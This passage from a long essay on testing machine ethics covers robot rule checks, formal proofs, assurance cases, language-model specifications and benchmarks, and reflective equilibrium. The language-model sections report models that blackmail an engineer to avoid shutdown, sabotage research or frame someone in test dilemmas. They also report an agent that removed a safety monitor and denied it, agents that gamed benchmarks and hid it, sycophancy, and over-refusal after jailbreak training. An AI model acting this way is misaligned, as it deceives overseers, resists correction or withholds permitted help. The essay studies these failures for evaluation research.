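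The calculation for the second failure includes the certainty of only one of the two rules that lead to "try again later". With both, the result is about 0.51. Even if every input were completely true, the strongest route to this action would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the model cannot pass for any patient. The developers have to change the certainties or the required value.

The rules also don't take earlier refusals into account. If a severely ill patient in an average mental state keeps refusing, the risk stays high and the answer is always "try again now". The check for loops can't detect this loop because the patient's refusals are part of it. So far, Dyoub and Lisi have implemented only the part that calculates risk, so they could still add a limit on repeated attempts.

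### What the proofs leave out

Each of these proofs is about a model. Bremner and colleagues wrote their robot's decision module in Python but checked a Java model of it, so the result also depends on an accurate translation. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works directly on the Python code. Their robot treats anything within 1.5 metres of a hazard as potentially dangerous, and proving that it respects this threshold doesn't show that 1.5 metres is the right distance.

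The number of states limits what a checker can cover. A fifth abstract action would have raised the consequence engine's sets of predictions from 65,536 to more than a million. Measurements add even more states, because a distance can have infinitely many values. Bremner and colleagues avoided this problem by having the checker consider true-or-false comparisons, such as whether one action keeps the human further from danger than another. They could do this because they designed the module for verification. An engineer who receives a finished program may not be able to simplify it this way.

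Learned components are even harder to verify formally. If a robot keeps learning, it may stop matching the verified model. Charisi and colleagues expect systems that learn new ethical principles to be a problem for both testing and proof.

### Why no program can check every program

There is also a mathematical limit. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a thought experiment in which a supposedly reformed villain hands over the source code of software she has written for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley towards people working on the track, and release her otherwise. The code determines which action is right, but no program can work out the answer in every such case.

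The proof starts from Alan Turing's work on the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called Judge could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Judge to check whether that program stops when given its own code. Contrary then runs forever if Judge outputs yes and stops if Judge outputs no. When Contrary is given its own code, Judge's output is wrong either way, so Judge can't exist.

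The villain can build the halting problem into the switch's software. She picks any program P and writes software that runs P for as many steps as there are digits in the incoming signal. The software sends the trolley towards the workers if P has stopped by then, and down the empty track otherwise. It always finishes quickly, but a signal that makes it kill people exists if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

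The theorem rules out a single method that works for *every* program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, or about all programs of a restricted kind. Englert and colleagues note that some cases are easy, such as programs without loops or jumps, which always stop. The abstract test of the consequence engine is also easy in this sense, because the checker can check all 65,536 sets of predictions.

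Regulators can also require manufacturers to find the proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a complete formal proof is routine even when finding one is hard. Under this policy, an engineer who can't prove her switch software safe can't install it, so nobody has to decide whether to imprison her. The policy will reject some harmless programs, which seems acceptable for a railway switch or a weapon.

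Englert and colleagues, who would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, worry that a government might use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error. This would be a poor excuse, because the government could have chosen a design it could verify, or not used the weapon.

### Assurance cases

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so engineers of safety-critical systems often combine them in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. Menon and Alexander extend this approach to ethics in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Developers have to state their ethical principles, justify them, and show how those principles led to specific design decisions. Menon and Alexander don't prescribe the principles, although they assume that the vehicle complies with human rights law.

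One of their examples is a self-driving car travelling between a small car and a truck. Keeping closer to the small car makes its own passengers safer in a collision, while keeping closer to the truck poses less risk to other people. An engineer might prove that the car follows either policy, but would still need an argument about which policy is fair.

The same problem arises for whole fleets. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting, could prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. But that total could hide a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians, who may never have agreed to it.

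For the ward robot, an ethics assurance case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules reflect what patients and staff need | Interviews, and test cases on which they agree | A situation that nobody mentioned |
| The program follows the rules whatever its sensors report | Model checking | A difference between the model and the code |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Tests on real wards, with a measure of situation coverage | A ward unlike the ones in the tests |
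| The remaining risks are fair | An argument that patients and outsiders can challenge | Patients who bear a risk they never accepted |

Combining evidence like this can make a weak method worth using. Alexander and colleagues call the rationale for one coverage measure in aircraft software "extremely flimsy", but think the industry is right to require it as one part of a broader safety effort. But a company that wants approval writes its own assurance case, and a long document can make weak evidence look strong. A regulator reading the ward robot's case might quickly accept the model checking but ask how many night nurses the company had interviewed.

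## Do these methods carry over to language models?

When Sean Welsh's program gives a wrong answer, Welsh can find the line responsible and change it. A language model has no such line because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers can't yet reliably find a rule such as "let competent patients refuse treatment" in them.

Some of the methods still work for language models if developers leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. Reddy and colleagues put a governor between a model and an airline's booking software, and Rehan's method edits a model's written instructions until the model passes its tests. Using tests to change the model itself is harder.

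### Test-first development without code

A developer can write a moral test, watch a model fail it, and train the model until it passes. But the refactoring step of Beck's cycle doesn't carry over, because there is no code in which the developer could replace two rules about tram tracks with one rule about people. Testers can only infer from the model's answers to new questions whether it has learned the general rule.

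Keeping the earlier tests passing is also harder with a language model. A programmer who adds an exception for smoke to the ward robot's code can see that the lines about medicine haven't changed. Training a model to respond to smoke changes parameters that the model may also use for medicine and many other things.

According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 partly with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, which OpenAI's own rules discouraged. Rerunning the old tests after each round of training would catch such a side effect only if one of them tested for flattery.

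### Developers' rules as specifications

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it first released in 2024. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. These documents are the closest thing language models have to a requirements specification.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains several kinds of guidance. Some are much easier to test than others. The examples in this table come from OpenAI, and the last column lists ways a tester might check them.

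| Kind of guidance | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Do not help a user make a bomb | Ask in many different ways, and check that ordinary chemistry questions still get answers |
| Default that users can change | Do not insult the user | Check that the model is polite by default and gives a roast when the user asks for one |
| Factors to balance | Avoid irreversible actions, but finish the task quickly | Accept a range of responses and fail the extremes |
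| Promise by the company | Do not optimize responses for revenue | Inspect the company's training records and decisions |

Conversations with the model can't settle whether OpenAI has kept its promise about revenue, because a reply that keeps someone chatting would have the same wording whether it was there to help the user or to make money.

When instructions conflict, the model should follow a *chain of command*, which gives each instruction a level of authority. This resembles the strict tiers in Welsh's program, but it ranks instructions by authority rather than by how much is at stake. Users can override a default but not a hard rule.

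The Model Spec also contains short examples that are almost test cases. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The response marked as compliant provides the plan, while the one marked as a violation first raises ethical questions about starting such a company. OpenAI serves as the test oracle, meaning that it decides which response is correct, and some ethicists would probably choose the other one.

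OpenAI tries to choose examples near a difficult boundary, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of those added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. Welsh likes obvious cases because failing one clearly means the program is wrong. Both positions are reasonable because Welsh is choosing tests while Mowshowitz wants guidance, so a document that serves both purposes needs both obvious and hard examples.

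### The October 2026 revision

The October revision reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should serve what people really intend, limit harm, be truthful and open about what it does, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

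Organizing OpenAI's Model Spec around five core values makes it apply to more situations but harder to test. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a response did that. OpenAI's own standard for a good rule is that one reader can write a response that another recognizes as clearly following or breaking it.

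Testers can still derive tests from the values by working through cases. The new text discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide later as the user's decision. A test could pass a model that sends the email, with or without a warning, and fail one that secretly softens the wording.

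Another new rule is almost impossible to test. It requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. A tester can compare a realistic scenario with an obviously artificial one, but both are evaluations, and the model may recognize both. Checking how it behaves outside tests requires monitoring real use.

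OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the document, teach something that conflicts with it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also show moral performance without moral competence, by giving the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behaving differently elsewhere. When training has taught a model to break a rule, OpenAI changes either the model's behaviour or the rule. Changing the rule improves compliance without improving the model, much as it did for Yaman and colleagues' firefighting drone.

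*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built from its Model Spec to measure compliance. The tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and attributes a small part of it to judging the older models by rules written later. Covering every statement is a sensible goal, but one or two examples can't show much about a rule that applies in millions of conversations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

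### Testing a constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Character is harder to test, because a single conversation can show that a model lied but not that it is honest.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether experimental Claude models could recall the constitution, how they answered open-ended questions about their values, and what they did in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to do better on the other two tests. A model could recite the constitution and still choose blackmail, so this correlation suggests that the models had learned more than the text.

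The models' answers still depended on whether a question was about what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not fully adopted the character that the constitution describes. The check takes few resources, and other developers could easily copy it.

### Three obstacles to testing competence

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing a language model for moral competence.

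The *facsimile problem* is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models were probably trained on most of the published moral test questions and on people's discussions of the answers, so a good answer to Footbridge could come from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model would get wrong by guessing what the tester wants to hear. UAB Reporter mentions one in which artificial insemination makes a father also a half-brother. Presumably a model that only associates such family relationships with incest would condemn the arrangement, while a model that followed the reasons would recognize that no incest took place.

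*Moral multidimensionality* means that many considerations can bear on a decision, and that their importance depends on the context. A tester can check for this by writing a scenario with replaceable parts. In the case of the patient who refuses her heart medicine, the relevant parts might be whether she is thinking clearly, how dangerous a missed dose would be, and whether anyone has explained the danger. The irrelevant parts might be the day of the week, the bed number and the name of the ward. With two versions of each of these six parts, there are 64 scenarios.

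The tester also has to vary the form of the question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they were multiple choice or called for a brief open reply.

Changing an irrelevant detail of a case is a convenient test because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, moving a missed dose from Monday to Tuesday should not change the model's advice, and people who disagree about what to advise can still agree that the day doesn't matter. But a model that always recommends calling a nurse would pass every test of this kind, so the tester also needs to change relevant details. For these changes, it may be enough to agree on which way the advice should shift. Making the missed dose more dangerous, for instance, should not make the model less likely to suggest calling a doctor.

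The third obstacle, *moral pluralism*, is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, while developers release the same model around the world. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may require a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures. Welsh's local tests were designed on the assumption that a robot belongs to one place, but a language model may have to work out from a few sentences which local standards apply, if any.

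Haas and colleagues recommend combining *adversarial* evaluations, designed to make an imitator fail, with *confirmatory* evaluations, designed to find positive evidence that the model responds to the considerations that matter.

A sceptic could rightly object that a good enough imitator would pass both. But a model that responds to the right considerations in hundreds of unfamiliar cases will probably do so in the next one, and that is most of what a hospital needs to know. Whether the model also understands those considerations matters more for questions such as whether we can blame it.

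### What 69 evaluations measured

Most existing tests are much simpler. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models.

| What the evaluation does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asks for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checks whether verdicts are consistent | 28 | 41% |
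| Checks whether users can steer the model towards a different moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
| Checks whether a verdict is reasonable, even if it differs from the reference | 10 | 15% |
| Checks whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

Fixed test cases are easy to reuse, but new models may have seen them in training. Reference answers also raise the question of who chose them. Snoswell and colleagues think many moral questions have no single correct answer, so they would rather check whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent.

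The 4% figure is probably the most worrying for anyone who plans to use a model as an adviser. If a tester asks what to do about a patient who refuses her medicine, a good first response might be to ask why. She may have had a bad reaction to the last dose. A multiple-choice test would mark that question wrong or not allow it. Snoswell and colleagues suspect that researchers neglect the ability to ask such questions because most experiments allow the model only one reply.

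The search for papers ended in July 2025, when their number was doubling about every 14 months. There are probably more than twice as many now, and the newer ones may be better.

Snoswell and colleagues also point out that language models are much better at understanding morality than at acting on it. They see this as an opportunity, since judging a response is usually easier than producing a good one. A model that can recognize bad behaviour could help train one that behaves well.

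### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons, so it does not need a correct verdict. In about 59% of its 1,000 moral scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act by itself. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another expert reviewed them, giving 23,018 criteria in total.

Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A model does well by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. Here is how this might work for the patient who refuses her medicine, with four invented criteria and the score expressed as a share of the total weight:

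| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the patient is thinking clearly | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs her right to refuse against the danger of a missed dose | +3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests telling a nurse | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends hiding the pill in her food | −3 | No | 3 |

The response scores 8 of 11 points, or 73%. It could get these points whether it recommended accepting the refusal or trying once more to persuade her.

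To check that the criteria don't favour one conclusion, the researchers had two groups of experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a statistically significant difference. Thirty scenarios are too few to detect a small bias, but a large one seems unlikely.

Another language model decides whether each response meets each criterion. When the researchers compared its decisions with an expert's, its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, was about 76%. This is accurate enough to compare models over thousands of criteria, but not for a developer to rely on in one important case.

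*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tested models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. The models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations. In one scenario, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help could hurt them in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the tutor was hindering learning and proposed a system that would improve learning for everyone, but it didn't address the conflict. GPT-5-mini acknowledged the conflict and suggested adapting the amount of help.

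Handoko and colleagues conclude that developers have trained models to avoid harm but not to reason well. This may be right, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A response can avoid harmful advice by giving very little advice, while weighing considerations takes work. It would be fairer to compare models with people on the same two groups of criteria.

Scores on *MoReBench* correlated little with scores in maths and coding. The largest model in a family did not always score highest, possibly because larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only a generated summary of the reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures the reasoning a model displays, which may differ from what produced its decision.

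Handoko and colleagues suggest using the criteria to train models as well. This could improve their reasoning, but it would also teach them to write what the judge scores highly. After such training, a high score on the same criteria would be weaker evidence of competence.

### Training on cases like the test

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how training for a test can go wrong. Their main test combined three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so 22% of the time.

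The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation to misbehave. They also tried training it on better-written answers to those dilemmas, and on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
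| Refusals in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The refusals in the second row were all correct answers to cases very similar to the test, yet training on them removed less than a third of the harmful choices. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate, broader behavioural audit, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

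This is a serious warning for test-first development. A developer who trains on cases like the test may get an excellent score and a model that is not much safer. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the remaining problem also becomes harder to detect, because the model now passes the test that used to reveal it. Holding back some of the cases wouldn't help much if they resembled the visible ones, so the hidden tests need to involve different kinds of situation.

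The experiments also suggest that the expected answer in a training case should include the reasons for it. To train a model about refused medicine, a developer might use conversations in which a daughter asks whether to hide her father's pills in his soup. The model would learn from the answers why competent people may refuse treatment, and might then apply those reasons when it controls a robot.

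However, the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of other improvements. The researchers got the better refusals by temporarily instructing the model to be honest, respect rules and acknowledge uncertainty. For the advice, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The rewriting clearly mattered, since the rate of harmful choices was 19% without it, but it can change an answer's tone and recommendations as well as its reasons.

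These results also do not show that the trained model acts because of the reasons it gives. The reasoning in the training data was the explanation that a user would see, and a model could learn to write a good explanation for a decision it made in some other way. The improvement on a different kind of test is better evidence of competence than the explanations.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why such documents work so well. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies' models might respond differently.

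### Training on several tests at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got more encouraging results from training guided by tests in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and social bias. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again.

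For each problem, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on just one of the benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional benchmark was hidden from them.

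The top method for each of the ten problems also improved scores on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in longer conversations in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (a model obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

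They also needed tests of what the model should still do. In an experiment on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with harmful requests, many methods just taught the model to refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that didn't. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests. Such models fail in the same way as a governor that blocks everything, and only a must-permit test can detect this.

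Even the successful methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions. Its performance fell in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in half of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' final test used conversations with new scenarios, but it measured deception, as the benchmarks did. The results therefore show that training against several deception tests can reduce deception in new settings, but not that it makes a model behave better in general, which is closer to what Kutasov and colleagues' broader audit measured.

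The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans couldn't run experiments or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is stronger evidence that easily repeated trial and error works than that the agents have better ideas.

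Trial and error also gives an agent a reason to cheat. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance, but some agents copied a benchmark's format and disguised what they were doing. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

In a further trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Because fixing one problem can make another worse, the agent had to reject any method that significantly worsened any of the ten problems. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This is weaker evidence than a hidden test would provide, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the agent was working to raise the same score that the researchers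 reported.

All ten problems already had good public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to work towards without one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for training methods, and refine the best methods themselves.

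## Is test-first development a form of reflective equilibrium?

Sean Welsh regards test-first development in machine ethics as an adaptation of *reflective equilibrium*, a philosophical method in which principles and judgments about cases can each be revised to fit the other. The comparison fits most of what the programmer does. But in Beck's cycle, a programmer who sees a test fail changes the code, and there is no step for deciding that the test is wrong. People who build a moral benchmark may later decide that one of its answers is wrong. The comparison therefore fails when a good principle conflicts with a test, unless the team has some way to decide that the test should change.

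### Judgements, principles and background theories

As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics to support his theory of justice.

Reflective equilibrium starts from *considered judgements*, which are moral judgements that people make under good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives Rawls's three conditions. The person should be able to reach the right answer (for example, by being reasonably well informed), be in a suitable state to judge, and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. A nurse who has just been shouted at by a patient is in a poor state to judge how long that patient should wait for painkillers.

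The person then looks for general principles that account for the judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until they are all consistent. Rawls treated firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points" that guide the search but could also be revised.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to their existing judgements and make only minor corrections to those judgements. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred the *wide* form, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and *background theories* from fields such as psychology and economics. Their judgements may change greatly as a result. Nobody can consider every relevant argument, so wide reflective equilibrium is an ideal that people can only approach.

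Daniels added an *independence constraint* to prevent circular reasoning. Suppose someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this judgement with the theory that people are not responsible for their choices. If the only reason to believe the theory is the original judgement, the theory adds no support for it.

### Matching the parts

Test-first development maps easily onto reflective equilibrium. A test case records a judgement, the code expresses a principle, and refactoring is a search for a simpler principle that covers the same cases.

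Suppose the tests are Switch (divert the trolley), Hospital (do not kill the patient) and Footbridge (do not push the man). A program that compares numbers of deaths passes only Switch, so the programmer adds an exception for surgeons and another for bridges. The programmer then replaces both exceptions with Welsh's condition about assumed risk, and all three tests pass. A philosopher could go through the same steps without writing code and call it adjusting principles to judgements.

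Welsh's advice to begin with obvious cases also has a counterpart in Rawls's suggestion to discard judgements that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement before the process begins. On an old-fashioned ward, the staff might be confident that patients should do as they are told and only faintly uneasy about overruling them. If they wrote tests only for what they were sure of, they would leave out the unease, which may be the better judgement.

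Considered judgements can be general, whereas a test case describes a particular situation. But a developer can turn some general judgements into tests. For example, to test the judgement that race should not affect how soon the robot answers a call, the developer can change only the patient's race in a hundred cases and require the same response.

### When the test might be wrong

Test-first development and reflective equilibrium differ in how they handle a failed test. In one case, a kidnapping victim is tied to the side track, and the program's risk condition makes it let five people die. If a new test for this case requires the robot to throw the switch, the ordinary test-first cycle allows the programmer only to change the code. In reflective equilibrium, the programmer could instead conclude that throwing the switch would be wrong here and change the expected answer.

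The same choice arises with Footbridge. Highstead and colleagues would keep the verdict against pushing and change the program, while the philosopher Peter Singer would reconsider the verdict. Singer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people object more strongly to pushing because our ancestors evolved in a world where they could kill each other that way but not with trolleys. Brain scans fit this explanation, since thinking about Footbridge activates areas associated with emotion more than thinking about Switch does. Singer sees no moral importance in how long a method of killing has existed.

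A developer who accepted this argument could change the expected answer in Footbridge to "push". It is less clear what to do about Hospital. Organ transplants are newer than trolleys, yet people still object to killing the patient. They may object only because cutting someone open is an ancient way to kill.

Ordinary test-first development is therefore closest to narrow reflective equilibrium, but stricter, because it doesn't allow even minor corrections to the judgements. This strictness helps make a passed test useful evidence, since the programmer could not change the expected answer to suit the program.

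### A rule for changing tests

The analogy holds only if a team has a rule for when it may change a test. Rawls's conditions and Daniels's constraint suggest that the team should have a reason to doubt the expected answer that doesn't depend on the principle that answer conflicts with, and that someone other than the programmer whose code is failing should make the decision.

For example, a ward robot might have passed thirty tests with the rule that it should not wake a patient unless a delay would harm her. A new test requires it to wake a patient at two in the morning for a pill. The programmer points out that the rule would be simpler without an exception for this pill. That is a reason to recheck the test, but not to change it. If a pharmacist then explains that the pill works just as well at breakfast, the team has an independent reason to change the test. The pharmacology is a background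 theory in Daniels's sense, because the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's views about waking patients.

The team should also keep the old answer and the reason for the change, because passing all 31 tests is much less impressive if the team changed twelve of the expected answers to get there.

Moral background theories can count too. The law on accepting danger gives Welsh's risk condition some support independent of trolley cases. But a theory of risk invented to explain Hospital and Footbridge couldn't justify changing the kidnapping test, since it would only repeat the judgements behind those two tests.

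Highstead and colleagues let programmers send vague tests back to the philosophers. Under the new rule, programmers would also need to be able to send back a clear test that they think is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division of labour, in which a philosopher builds principles around the public's verdicts on particular cases. This keeps the philosopher's own theories from influencing the verdicts, but the judgements and principles are hard to adjust to each other because they belong to different people.

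### Trading off judgements and principles

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. It gives each combination of judgements and principles three scores:

- *Account* measures how closely the judgements match what the principles imply.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more.
- *Faithfulness* measures how many of the starting judgements survive.

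The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

The formulas are simple enough to apply to the trolley tests by hand. Suppose the model contains four statements: the verdicts on Switch, Hospital and Footbridge, and the principle "always save the most lives". Faithfulness is 1 − (l/n)², where l is the number of starting judgements that the developer drops or reverses and n is the number of statements. Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of statements they settle, including the principles themselves. The judgements match the principles in every row of the table, so account is always 1. The last row adds Welsh's risk condition as a fifth statement.

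| What the developer does | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with the original weights | Z with the last two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three verdicts, with a separate rule for each | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Always saves the most lives, and reverses the verdicts on Hospital and Footbridge | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Keeps only the Hospital verdict and its rule, and deletes the other two tests | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
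| Keeps all three verdicts, with one rule based on assumed risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original weights, changing two verdicts is better than keeping three separate rules, but swapping the last two weights reverses this. Beisbart and colleagues likewise say that whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as an old complaint holds, depends on the weights. They leave open whether the method, the topic or the person using the method should determine the weights.

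In the third row, deleting two tests scores as well as reversing two verdicts to fit a principle that covers all three cases, because any single principle gets full marks for systematicity however little it explains. Similarly, in one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the process drops a starting judgement because the final theory doesn't explain it, even though the judgement contradicts nothing. On the ward, that judgement could be that the robot should raise the alarm when there is smoke, so a developer should not delete a test just because no elegant rule covers it.

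The perfect score in the last row shows why it is worth looking for a new principle before changing a verdict. But the formula counts principles regardless of how complicated they are. "Divert the trolley, spare the patient and don't push the man" would also score 1 if the developer entered it as a single principle. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the model, so somebody has to decide in advance which ones are too complicated.

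The computer searches for the best combination by alternating between two steps. It chooses the theory that gives the highest Z for the current judgements, then the judgements that give the highest Z for that theory, and stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and never lowers Z. In 500 runs with random starting judgements, it reached the highest possible Z 95% of the time. Ordinary test-first development uses only the first step.

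This is a model of narrow reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues suggest adding background theories as fixed limits on which statements can be true together. The pharmacist's information could then rule out the statement that a late pill would harm the patient.

### Coherent prejudices

The most common objection to reflective equilibrium is that prejudices can be coherent too. Richard Brandt argued that how strongly a person holds their initial beliefs is no evidence that those beliefs are credible. If they aren't, the person may make them consistent and still be wrong.

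A test suite can be coherent and still encode a moral mistake. Suppose the staff on a ward believe that patients who complain a lot exaggerate their pain, so they write twenty tests in which the robot answers those patients last. The tests agree with each other and a short rule passes them all, but a robot that follows the rule will make these patients wait even when their pain is as bad as they say.

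One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from T. M. Scanlon, is that the justification comes from examining the judgements and the principles behind them. The reply has some force for readable code. Each of the twenty tests might look harmless, but the refactored program contains the rule "patients who complain often wait longer", and somebody who reads it may object. The reply is weaker for a language model trained on the same cases, since nobody can read the rule.

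Another reply is that the objection applies mainly to the narrow form. In the wide form, the staff would also have to consider research on pain. If it showed that frequent complainers suffer as much as other patients, the staff would have a reason to change all twenty tests. But somebody has to look for the research, and people rarely investigate beliefs that everyone around them shares.

Defenders of the method answer Singer in the same way, by treating the evolutionary argument as one more background theory. They can also allow for the effects of order and wording on moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which professional philosophers were susceptible to both, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A test writer can easily check for order effects by presenting the cases to different people in different orders, and can then set aside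 any verdict that depends on the order.

Singer complains that a method that can absorb every criticism is nearly empty. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method does forbid declaring a class of judgements justified before the process starts, or keeping a class of considered judgements out of it. The complaint is more serious for a test suite, because a team that can always change either the code or the test can end every project with all its tests passing. The team should therefore record its changes and also try the finished program on cases that did not influence them.

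Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give a more extreme example, in which someone's considered judgement is that people ought to kill at random. Rawls's conditions would not exclude this judgement, because they concern the person's state and not the judgement's content. Defenders reply that a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable conclusions, and that this doesn't discredit science.

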